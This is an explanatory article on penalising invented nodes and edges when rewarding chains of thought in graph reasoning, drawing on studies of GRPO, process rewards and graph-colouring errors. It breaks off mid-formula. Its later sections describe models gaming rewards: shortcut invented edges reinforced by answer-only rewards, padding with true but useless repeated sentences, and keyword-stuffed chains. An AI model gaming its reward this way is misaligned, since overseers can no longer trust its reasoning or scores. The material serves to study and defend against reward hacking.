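# Penalising Invented Nodes and Edges in Chain-of-Thought Rewards for Graph Reasoning

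## Graph problems, chains of thought and rewards

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, then refine it for particular tasks. In graph reasoning, the model receives a description of a network, such as a set of towns and the roads between them, and answers a question about it, such as whether a traveller can get from one town to another. The model usually writes out its reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions roads that are not in the description. If the training procedure awards points for good responses, its designers can subtract points for each invented road, which is called a hallucination penalty.

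Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, point out that classical methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm can find a route through a small network without error and with far less computation than a language model. They still train language models on graph problems because a short program can check the responses, and because they hope the skill will carry over to tasks with a hidden graph structure, such as answering a question that takes several linked facts or planning a series of actions. Randomly generated problems are also very unlikely to appear in a model's pretraining text, so it cannot simply recall the answers.

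### Graphs and how a prompt describes them

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. The graphs here are undirected, so a path may follow an edge in either direction. An edge can carry a number, called its weight, which may stand for a distance or a cost.

Two nodes are connected if the graph contains a path between them, even if they don't share an edge. In the connectivity problem, the answer is yes if two given nodes are connected and no otherwise. The shortest-path problem is to find the path between two nodes whose edge weights have the smallest sum, which may not be the path with the fewest edges. NLGraph is a set of test problems that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) built for *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* One of its five-node graphs has edges 1–2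 and 2–3 of weight 3 and edges 0–1, 0–2 and 1–4 of weight 1. From node 3 to node 1, the path 3, 2, 1 has a total weight of 6, while the path 3, 2, 0, 1 has one more edge but a total weight of 5.

The running example is simpler and has no weights. Its nodes are 0 to 5 and its edges are 0–1, 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5. It falls into two pieces, with nodes 0, 1 and 2 in one and nodes 3, 4 and 5 in the other. Two questions about it will recur:

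- Question A: are nodes 0 and 2 connected? Yes, through node 1.
- Question B: are nodes 0 and 5 connected? No, because no edge joins the two pieces.

A graph has to be written as text before a language model can work on it. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compared nine ways to do this. The simplest is a list of pairs, which for the running example would be (0, 1) (1, 2) (3, 4) (4, 5). Another goes node by node: node 1 is connected to nodes 0 and 2, and so on. Others describe the graph as a group of people, some of whom are friends or have written papers together. The wording mattered a good deal for the models of the time. When PaLM 62B, a Google model, had to list a node's neighbours without seeing worked examples, it was right 19.8% of the time with pairs and 53.8% with the node-by-node form. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the node-by-node form putting a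 node's neighbours in one place. Zhang and colleagues use a similar form in their training prompts, listing the nodes first and then each node's edges, with weights where the problem has them.

However the problem is worded, the prompt contains the whole graph, so a program can check any edge in a model's output against a complete list, which is not available for most factual questions.

### Chains of thought

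A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a line. A sound chain for question A has two steps, one citing edge 0–1 and one citing edge 1–2, followed by the answer yes.

A model can also get question A right with a bad chain. Suppose it writes that an edge joins 0 and 2, and concludes that they are connected. The answer is correct, but the graph has no edge 0–2. On question B, suppose it writes the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and answers yes. Four of the path's five edges exist, but 2–3 does not, and the answer is wrong.

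Adding an edge to a graph can join two separate pieces but can never split one. If the correct answer to a connectivity question is yes, an invented edge therefore cannot change it to no, provided the rest of the reasoning is sound. If the correct answer is no, an invented edge can change it to yes only by helping to connect the pieces that contain the two nodes. Many invented edges therefore leave the final answer unchanged.

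Wang and colleagues recorded a real counterpart of question B. The graph had the edges 0–4, 1–3, 1–2, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–5 and 5–6, and the question was whether a path joins nodes 4 and 5. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered yes and gave the path 4, 0, 6, 2, 5. Node 0's only neighbour is node 4, so the model had invented the edge 0–6, which connected two separate parts of the graph. GPT-4 answered the same question correctly. Models can also get edge weights wrong. On the five-node shortest-path problem described above, GPT-3.5-Turbo listed the path 3, 2, 0, 1 with a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, although the edge 2–3 has a weight of 3.

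"Graph reasoning" here means reasoning about a graph that the prompt supplies, whatever form the reasoning takes. The term has another meaning in the literature. In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) train models to write their own reasoning as a graph while solving mathematics and programming problems. Each node is a step of the reasoning, with an identifier, a list of the steps it builds on, and its content. Part of the reward depends on the graph's shape. For example, the response gains points if a path leads from the starting facts to the answer, and loses some if the reasoning breaks into separate pieces. None of these shape rewards tests whether a step is true, so a response to question A that asserted the edge 0–2 could still earn the full shape reward.

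### Training by reinforcement learning

One way to refine a model is to show it worked solutions and train it to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, only a way of scoring what the model produces. As *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the procedure, training repeats a short loop:

1. Take a question and let the model write several responses to it. Each complete response, chain and answer together, is a rollout.
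2. Score every rollout. The score is its reward.
3. Adjust the model so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The approach suits problems whose answers a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the approach is central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Most current training uses one of two algorithms for the adjustment, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO normally trains a second model, often about as large as the main one, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save that expense. GRPO compares each rollout with the others sampled for the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath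 experiments, and computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four rollouts on question A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges 0–1 and 1–2 form a path | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Edge 0–2 joins the nodes directly | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Node 1 has no neighbour but 0 | No | 0 | −1 |
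| Node 2 has no edges | No | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To limit the change, the algorithm caps the effect of a single update, and a separate term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

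The chain with the invented edge receives the same advantage as the sound one because the reward depends only on the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when GRPO rewards only the answer, every step within a rollout also receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

If all four rollouts score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare results. If only one of the four rollouts had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 instead of +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a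 bias towards questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. The same division rescales any penalty in the reward.

### Scoring the answer or the steps

An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone, while a process reward also scores the steps of the chain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes them by where in the response the reward is given. With an outcome reward, the last token receives the score of the whole response and every earlier token receives zero. With step-level rewards, the last token of each step receives that step's score, and training maximises the expected sum of these scores.

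A process reward that scores false steps lower than true ones can break the tie between the two correct rollouts in the table. The sound chain consists of two true statements about the graph, while the other relies on a false one.

GRPO can use step scores in more than one way. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that normalises the scores of all steps in the group together. Each token then gets the sum of the normalised scores from that point in the response onwards, so tokens in different parts of a rollout can have different advantages. Zhang and colleagues instead average the step scores and add the result to the points for the answer. This gives each rollout a single reward, so under the formula above a bad step lowers the advantage of the whole rollout, including its good steps.

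Evidence that step scores help goes back at least to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared models trained to judge solutions by having each one pick the best of 500 candidates per problem. Judges trained on step-by-step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every amount of training data tested. But these judges were choosing among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning is a much harder test of a judge, because the model being trained keeps adjusting its output to whatever the judge scores highly.

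Step scores can come from a process reward model or a rule-based check. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a chain. It can handle steps that no simple program could assess, but it needs labelled steps for training. People supplied these labels at first. Later work estimated them automatically from the outcomes of sampled solutions, though Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones. A rule-based check needs no training because a program applies a fixed test to each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, and so brings back the opacity and openness to gaming that checkable answers had removed.

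The rule suits graph problems because a program can test whether edge 2–3 exists by looking it up in a list of four edges. Extracting the claimed edges from free-form sentences is harder, so Zhang and colleagues make the model write its reasoning in a prescribed format between markers. Their program rebuilds the graph with NetworkX, a standard software library, checks each step against it, and deducts 2 points for a step with an invented node or edge.

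### Reward hacking

Designers who want sound reasoning about graphs reward a stand-in for it, either correct answers or steps that pass a check. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to the gap between the measured quantity and the real goal. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded a program for collecting items as well as for winning. The program learned to circle in one small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race.

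In the graph version, a model could answer yes to every connectivity question by asserting a direct edge between the two nodes. Half of NLGraph's connectivity questions have the answer yes, so this model would be right half the time without any reasoning. An outcome reward would discourage the habit on questions like B, as long as some rollouts in the group answered no, but not on questions like A. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart might earn full reward while inventing an edge in every "yes" response.

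Scoring the steps closes that loophole but gives the model more to exploit. Yang and colleagues argue that every component added to a reward gives the model another way to hack it, and that rewards for the answer alone are harder to hack because they have fewer components.

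## What an invented graph element is and how often models produce one

An invented element is a node, edge or edge weight that a model describes as part of the graph when it is not. In the running example, a model invents a node if it writes that the graph has a node 6, and an edge if it writes that 2–3 is an edge. It invents a weight if it gives edge 0–1 a length of 4, because the edges in that graph have no weights.

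An invented element meets two conditions. The graph must lack the element, which a lookup can confirm, and the model must present it as part of the graph in the prompt, which depends on the model's wording. Because the prompt lists every edge, a model that infers an unlisted edge 0–2 from edges 0–1 and 1–2 has still invented it.

### Statements that are not inventions

A careless count could confuse inventions with several other kinds of statement. The table gives an example of each on the running graph. Its last column shows the result of a simple program that flags any two node numbers joined by a dash in the text if the pair is missing from the edge list.

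| Statement | Kind | Pair search |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 is an edge | Invented edge | Flags it |
| 0–1 and 3–4 share a node | False claim about real elements | Passes it |
| Node 1 has no neighbour but 0 | Forgotten edge (1–2) | Passes it |
| 0–1 and 3–4 are edges, so nodes 0 and 4 are connected | Invalid inference from true edges | Passes it |
| 3–4 is an edge (in answer to question A) | True but irrelevant | Passes it |

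The program is right every time, flagging only the invented element. The three statements in the middle are also wrong, and mistakes like them can lead to a wrong answer, but a penalty for invented elements doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover a miscount such as "the graph has five edges", which implies an extra edge but doesn't name one that a program could look up.

A forgotten edge has the opposite effect to an invented one. It can turn a correct yes on a connectivity question into a no, but never a no into a yes. It is also harder to find, because a model can forget edge 1–2 by never mentioning it, whereas the model in the table wrote a sentence that a program could test.

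### Hard cases

The pair search does much worse on the next set of statements.

| Statement | Invented element? | Pair search |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose 2–3 were an edge | No | Flags it wrongly |
| There is no edge 2–3 | No | Flags it wrongly |
| 2–3 is an edge. No, 2–3 is not in the list | Yes, in the first sentence | Flags both sentences |
| 2–1 is an edge (in a directed graph with an edge from 1 to 2 only) | Yes | Misses it unless it checks the order |
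| Edge 0–1 has weight 4 (in a graph where its weight is 2) | Yes, the weight | Misses it |
| Node 2's neighbours are 1 and 3 | Yes, edge 2–3 | Misses it |
| The path is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes, edge 2–3 | Misses it |

Good reasoning often needs suppositions and denials. To show that nodes 0 and 5 are not connected, a model has to establish that no edge leads from nodes 0, 1 and 2 to nodes 3, 4 and 5. A careful chain may go through the missing pairs one at a time. The pair search would flag every line of that chain but pass one that guessed the right answer without checking anything.

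The retracted edge counts as invented because the model first stated it as given. Whether to count it against the whole response depends on the purpose of the count. If each step gets its own score, the step is still false even though the model later corrects it. If the aim is to explain wrong answers, a retracted edge is unlikely to be the cause, since the model went on without it. The pair search also flags the correction, so a model gets more flags for correcting a mistake than for leaving it in place.

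In a directed graph, an edge is an ordered pair, so an edge from 2 to 1 differs from an edge from 1 to 2. In the undirected running example, 2–1 and 1–2 are the same edge, and a program that checked the order would flag a true statement. A wrong weight counts as an invented element because the definition treats weights as elements. GPT-3.5-Turbo made this error in the NLGraph problem described earlier, when it gave a weight of 1 to an edge of weight 3.

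The word "connected" can mean that two nodes share an edge or that a path joins them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses "Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 7" in its prompts to describe an edge. In a connectivity question, similar wording describes a path. If a path joins nodes 0 and 2 but no edge does, "Node 0 is connected to node 2" is an invented edge on the first reading and a true conclusion on the second.

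Published counts of invented graph elements use different definitions. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) count any mention of a nonexistent node or edge. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) count any edge that appears in the output but not in the input graph. Read literally, both definitions include cases where a model correctly says that an edge does not exist.

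### Invented edges in graph colouring

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, counted only claims that an edge exists, and checked by hand the ones that appeared false. Their task was graph colouring, in which the model must give each node one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, or report that this is impossible.

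Every edge is a constraint, so an invented edge can make a colourable graph seem uncolourable but cannot do the reverse. Two colours are enough for the running example, but if a model invents edge 0–2, nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle. A triangle needs three colours, so the model may wrongly answer that two are not enough.

The study covered six reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. Heyman and Zylberberg ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and Grok at two. They used two sets of problems:

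- Four nodes and two colours. The set contains all 63 graphs on four numbered nodes that have at least one edge, and 40 of them are colourable.
- Eight nodes and four colours. The set contains 500 random graphs, 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23, and 306 of them are colourable.

Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" version describes a graph with nodes numbered from 0 and lists its edges as pairs. The "Friends" version names people, from Alice to Heather in the larger problems, and lists who is friends with whom. It says that they are all going to a party in coloured shirts and that nobody wants to wear the same colour as a friend. Each model answered every problem five times in each wording, which gives 1,530 responses per wording for the colourable eight-node problems.

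The four-node problems caused almost no errors, but results on the eight-node problems varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of colourable problems in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in the Math wording and two and five, respectively, in the Friends wording. For every model setting except Grok at high effort, most errors were calling a colourable graph uncolourable, the error that an invented edge would produce.

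Heyman and Zylberberg wrote parsers to find invented edges by scanning the responses for claims about particular edges. They reviewed the apparent false claims by hand, discarded false alarms and adjusted the parsers. They then added each response's invented edges to the true graph and tested whether it was still colourable. If it was not, the answer "impossible" would have been correct for the graph the model described.

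In the Math wording, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been correct if the invented edges had existed. The same was true of 15 of Gemini's 16 wrong "impossible" answers in the Friends wording. The share was much lower for Grok at low effort, at 17 of 143 in the Math wording.

These shares are percentages of wrong answers only. DeepSeek-R1's 33 cases are about 2% of its 1,530 responses to colourable Math problems, and Grok's 17 are about 1%. Grok's share is low both because it had fewer harmful inventions and because it made many other mistakes. The Gemini figure is based on only 16 wrong answers, which may represent fewer separate mistakes because the model sometimes repeated a response word for word when asked again.

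Many responses contained an invented edge but did not wrongly answer "impossible". In some, the graph was uncolourable anyway or was still colourable with the extra edge. In a considerable number of others, Heyman and Zylberberg noticed that the model corrected itself before finishing, though they had no systematic way to count these.

The counts are approximate lower bounds, because manual review removed false alarms but did not look for claims that the parsers had missed. Some models' chains of thought were also hidden. For Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort, the researchers could search only the explanation given with the answer, and they did so only when the model wrongly answered "impossible". The explanations from o1-mini and from o3-mini at lower effort were not reliably detailed enough to search.

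### Whether the invented edges caused the errors

A chain of thought does not always reflect how the model reached its conclusion, so an invented edge in the text may not be the reason for the answer. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore designed a test that relied only on final answers and used a pattern in the invented edges. The random graphs were generated without favouring any node, so missing edges were spread roughly evenly, but the models mostly invented edges between the highest-numbered nodes. In the Math wording, the most commonly invented edge was generally 6–7, and 5–6 was also common. In the Friends wording, it was the edge between George and Heather, the last two people on the list.

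The researchers generated two new sets of colourable eight-node graphs, each with 100 graphs for every edge count from 20 to 23. In the first set, every graph had at least one missing edge that would make it uncolourable if added. In the second, which they called adversarial, edge 6–7 was always such an edge. If invented edges cause errors and models favour inventing 6–7, the error rate should rise from the original colourable problems to the first new set, and again to the adversarial set.

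It did so for almost all models and both wordings, and the pattern was less clear only where a model made few errors of any kind. For Claude and for Grok at low effort, the share of wrong "impossible" answers that the invented edges would justify also rose sharply at each stage. These two models made many unrelated errors on ordinary problems, but invented edges became the main source of error on problems built to expose them.

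The rise from the original problems to the first new set is weak evidence by itself, because the new graphs have more edges and error rates tend to grow with the number of edges. Comparing the two new sets is better, since their edge counts match, but this comparison may still be flawed. Requiring one particular missing edge to be critical favours graphs with many critical missing edges, and these may have fewer valid colourings. Renumbering the adversarial graphs so that the critical pair was 0–1 would have separated the effect of the numbering from the effect of the graph.

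Another result in the study makes that flaw less worrying. The researchers had previously blamed errors on the difficulty of searching for a colouring. But when they held the number of edges fixed at 19 or 20, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to make fewer errors on graphs that are harder to colour without backtracking. That kind of difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in errors on the adversarial set, although the researchers checked only two models.

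Grok and o3-mini, both at high effort, also attempted 500 problems with 12 nodes and six colours. Their error rates were within a few per cent, but much higher than on eight-node problems. In three of the four combinations of model and wording, most wrong "impossible" answers contained invented edges that would have made the answer correct if they were real. The exception was Grok with the Math wording, where 9 of 24 did. The most frequently invented edge was 10–11, which again joins the two highest-numbered nodes.

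### Forgotten edges

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, because a missing edge is harder to detect in a model's reasoning than a false claim. They judged from indirect evidence that models forgot edges much less often than they invented them. The errors fit that view. Forgetting an edge removes a constraint, so it should lead to invalid colourings, which were much less common than wrong answers of "impossible".

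The balance is different on much larger graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models to find a path between two nodes of a directed graph, where a path always existed. They read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought from 40 failures on problems that required searching at least 300 steps ahead to find the right first move. A chain could contain more than one fault.

| Fault in the chain | Model answered "no path" (20 cases) | Model gave a wrong path (20 cases) |
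|---|---|---|
| Forgot a needed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a branch at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

When the model wrongly answered "no path", it had usually forgotten an edge, while the most common fault in wrong paths was an invented edge. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, the model both forgot an edge partway along and invented one. Which fault shows up depends on the question, because forgetting an edge makes a colouring problem easier and a path harder to find, and inventing one does the opposite. Models may rarely forget edges in eight-node graphs, but this does not justify assuming the same for graphs with hundreds of edges.

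Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured how often a response contained at least one invented edge. The rate exceeded 50% in some settings and was much lower for the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, than for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. It generally fell as the problems became harder, but only because the models more often gave an incomplete path or answered that there was none. A model can therefore invent fewer edges while getting more answers wrong.

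### Edges more often than nodes

In an older experiment, GPT-4 invented edges but never the names of nodes. Stechly and colleagues gave it 500 proposed colourings of small graphs and asked it to point out any edge whose two ends had the same colour. It invented edges in 256 cases, typically by picking two nodes of the same colour and claiming that an edge joined them. In 107 cases it misstated a node's colour, which is a false claim about a real element.

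Invented edges appeared in 72 of 100 responses to correct colourings but in only 26 of 100 responses to random ones. A correct colouring has no violations, so any violation a model reports in one is made up, whereas a random colouring has so many that even a guess is often right.

In an earlier version of the study, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 had to colour a graph, check its own colouring and try again if it found a mistake. In 40 runs it produced a correct colouring at some point but never identified one as correct. In 39 of those runs, its checks wrongly described pairs of nodes as adjacent and the same colour.

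Shen (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Distortion in LLM Graph Reconstruction*, found that three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also rarely invented nodes. Each model received three quarters of a graph's edges and had to return the complete list. Across 135 responses, Shen's parser discarded 509 pairs, all but seven of them duplicates. The other seven either linked a node to itself or included a node that did not exist.

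The models added many false edges, which Shen counted separately from the missing ones. One response had the right number of edges even though the model had added 19 false edges and left out 19 real ones, so comparing totals would have missed both errors. But guessing the withheld edges was part of the task, so the models were not reporting what the prompt contained, and their wrong guesses are not inventions in the sense defined above.

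### Possible causes

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse the prompt with their own earlier reasoning, which is less reliable. They also suspect that models represent numbers or orderings poorly, which would make higher-numbered nodes easier to mix up. They did not test either idea.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, studied the question in small models trained from scratch. They generated a ten-node graph and trained a model on problems that each showed part of the graph and required a path within that part. Early in training, the model often used edges that existed in the full graph but were missing from the part shown. With enough training data it learned to use only the edges shown, but with very little data it kept using the missing ones.

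When the prompt contained no graph and the model had to rely on memory, long training instead led it to skip intermediate nodes, as if it had replaced the path 0, 1, 2 with an edge 0–2. Both mechanisms require a memorised graph. Heyman and Zylberberg's graphs were random, so neither mechanism readily explains why models kept inventing edge 6–7.

### Newer models

A brief search of preprints found no count of invented edges for the leading models of 2026. The most recent measurement found, by Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, covers models built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, and gives the rates only in a chart. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that most of the reasoning models they tested fell below 50% accuracy on graphs of more than 120 nodes. They attribute this to errors in individual steps, poor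 memory and redundant reasoning, but accuracy figures don't show how many of the failures involved an invented edge.

The 2025 rates probably overstate how often current models fail on eight-node graphs, since o3-mini at high effort already made no errors there in the Math wording. The rate for current models on larger graphs is unknown.

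## How rewards for reasoning steps are gamed

A model that invents an edge may simply have made a mistake; the invented step is a hack only if the reward favours it. Heyman and Zylberberg's models kept inventing edge 6–7 in colouring problems even though this led to wrong answers, and a reward for correct answers would not encourage that.

### Telling a hack from an error

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines hacking as a change during training in which outputs that raise the measured reward become more common while the quality the designers wanted gets worse. Researchers could test whether invented steps fit this definition by sampling chains at several points in training, counting the invented steps, and measuring quality by some means other than the reward. If invented steps become more common and quality does not rise, the model is probably gaming the reward. If the rate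 was high from the start and stays level or falls, the steps are errors that training has not removed. Distinguishing these cases requires counts from more than one point in training, but Heyman and Zylberberg took all their counts from finished models.

A reward can favour a reasoning step without being based on it. Suppose a model writes ten rollouts on question A. Five assert an edge 0–2 and answer yes. The other five search for a path. Four of them find it and answer yes, but the fifth misses edge 1–2 and answers no. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.33, and the wrong one has −3. The shortcut averages +0.33 and the honest search averages −0.33, so training makes the shortcut more common. This applies only to questions whose answer is yes, since the shortcut fails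 on questions like B.

The test can mislead if chains also grow longer. If 2% of a model's statements are inventions, scattered at random, about 82% of ten-statement chains contain none, but only about 45% of forty-statement chains do. The number of inventions per chain would rise with length even if the model were as careful as before.

### Right answers that reinforce invented steps

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, looked for this pattern in open-book question answering, where the prompt contains a passage and the model must answer from it. The passage corresponds to the edge list. A sentence is faithful if the passage supports it, and an unfaithful sentence in a chain corresponds roughly to an invented edge. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged every sentence and accepted those that state no facts, such as "Wait, I need to think".

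The table gives results for two small reasoning models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is faithful | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Every sentence of the chain is faithful | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Every key sentence is faithful | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Attack question succeeds | 59.5% | 48.8% |

The 6% figure is strict because a single unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. In the 1.5B model's chains, 21% of statements were unfaithful when the final answer was correct, and 41% when it was wrong. The researchers identified the key sentences by removing sentences one at a time, picking the one whose removal most lowered the probability the model gave the answer, and tracing back from it to the passage. These key sentences were all faithful in only 39% of chains. An outcome reward would therefore reinforce many false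 statements.

The attack questions tested whether unfaithful sentences do harm when the answer happens to be right. GPT-5.2 read a chain with its unfaithful sentences marked and wrote five new questions meant to trigger the same confusion. The small model answered each question five times, and only the question with the most errors entered the attack set. The 59.5% success rate therefore covers only the most error-prone question from each set of five. If each of the five had an independent one-in-six chance of causing an error, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. The prompt also told GPT-5.2 to add distractors, and Nie and colleagues report no control set of equally tricky questions unrelated to the unfaithful sentences. The attacks show that these models are easy to mislead, but not how much the original invented steps contribute.

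The better evidence comes from tracking the 1.5B model through training. Under GRPO with a reward for the answer alone, its answers on NewsQA became more faithful while its chains became less so. By the end, the answers' F1 score, which measures the words they share with the reference answers, had fallen from 34.1 to 28.6. This fits the test for hacking, with two reservations. The chain measure is the strict one, which penalises length, and the study does not report whether the chains grew. A wordier answer can also have a lower F1 score without being wrong.

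The results on the attack set are less clear. The 1.5B model answered 40.5% of these questions faithfully before training and 52.9% after answer-only GRPO, so training on answers alone did not make it easier to mislead. But the questions were chosen because the untrained model failed them, and almost any change to the model would probably improve its score.

### True steps that add nothing

One remedy is to score each sentence for faithfulness. Nie and colleagues' proposed training method, FaithRL, uses a small detector called HHEM-2.1 to give each faithful sentence +1 and each unfaithful one −1. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1 instead. On 200 hand-labelled responses, the detector had 86% precision and 83% recall.

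Models gamed this reward by writing sentences that were true but useless. In one example, the 1.5B model had to say whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It wrote several hundred words, repeatedly stating that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*. It mentioned dates for both men but never compared them. Nearly every sentence earned a point because it agreed with the passage. The equivalent in a graph task would be repeating "0–1 is an edge" ten times, which contains no invented nodes or edges.

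*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related behaviour in other models trained on step scores. These models learned to write plausible steps that had no bearing on their final answer.

FaithRL discourages the repetition with what Nie and colleagues call an information-gain penalty. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence, called its anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the sentence is faithful, the sentence counts as redundant and its reward becomes:

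reward = 1 − 0.2 × (number of redundant sentences so far with the same anchor)

The first repeat of a sentence earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. The reward from this rule never falls below zero, so a redundant sentence always scores better than an unfaithful one. A separate penalty lowers the reward of chains that repeat strings of words.

An earlier design counted every similar sentence that came before, which punished long chains heavily. It gave a larger penalty than the anchor rule to 71% of penalised responses longer than 500 tokens. But the anchor rule can penalise repetition too lightly, because if each paraphrase is closest to the one just before it, every repeat has a new anchor and loses only 0.2. The rule would also work poorly on graphs, where a similarity measure may treat "0–1 is an edge" and "1–2 is an edge" as redundant because only two digits differ. A program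 that compared the edges themselves would avoid both problems.

Nie and colleagues report that the penalty applied during training at rates ranging from 9.8% for Qwen3-1.7B to 15.5% for the 1.5B model. These rates measure repetition, though the paper treats them as rates of reward hacking. To show hacking, it would need to report how repetition grew without the penalty.

When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also resamples, cutting the chain there and having the model continue again from the last faithful step. Training uses both versions. If the original scores −1 and the new version +1, the shared opening receives 0 on average, while training discourages the old continuation and encourages the new one. For the 1.5B model, the new version scored higher 83% of the time. Resampling reduced the share of chains with an unfaithful sentence from 88% to 61%.

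The next table shows averages over five question sets. Each cell gives the percentage of faithful answers, then the F1 score.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL performed best on both measures for every model. In the 1.5B model's NewsQA chains that reached a correct answer, it also cut the share of unfaithful sentences from 21% to 7.5%, although the study gives no matching figure for answer-only GRPO.

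Most of FaithRL's gain in faithfulness on the 1.5B model depended on resampling, which shows the model a better continuation from the point where it went wrong. Removing the information-gain penalty from training lowered the averages only slightly, to 77.9% faithful answers and an F1 of 61.1. Removing the penalty for repeated strings lowered them to 74.1% and 54.7. Removing resampling lowered them to 67.2% and 54.3, a loss of 12.6 percentage points in faithfulness, which Nie and colleagues report as a relative drop of 15.77%. Without resampling, but with sentence scores and both penalties, the answers were barely more faithful than before training and less faithful than after answer-only GRPO.

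### Keywords and names

Some rewards measure only whether a chain looks like good reasoning. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions and tried a "thinking quality" reward. Any chain longer than 20 characters earned half the points, while 30% depended on words such as "first", "then" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. A chain could earn full marks without containing a single true statement. Kansal and Jha report that the reward often led to hacking and unhelpful chains, but they do not count how the keywords spread during training.

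Trained judges can have similar weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that process reward models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

Kansal and Jha replaced the keywords with names. They generated each question from a path through a medical knowledge graph, whose edges are facts such as a drug treating a disease. The new reward checks how many of the path's entities the chain names:

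coverage = (entity words from the path that appear in the chain) / (all entity words on the path)

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + bonus, 1.5)

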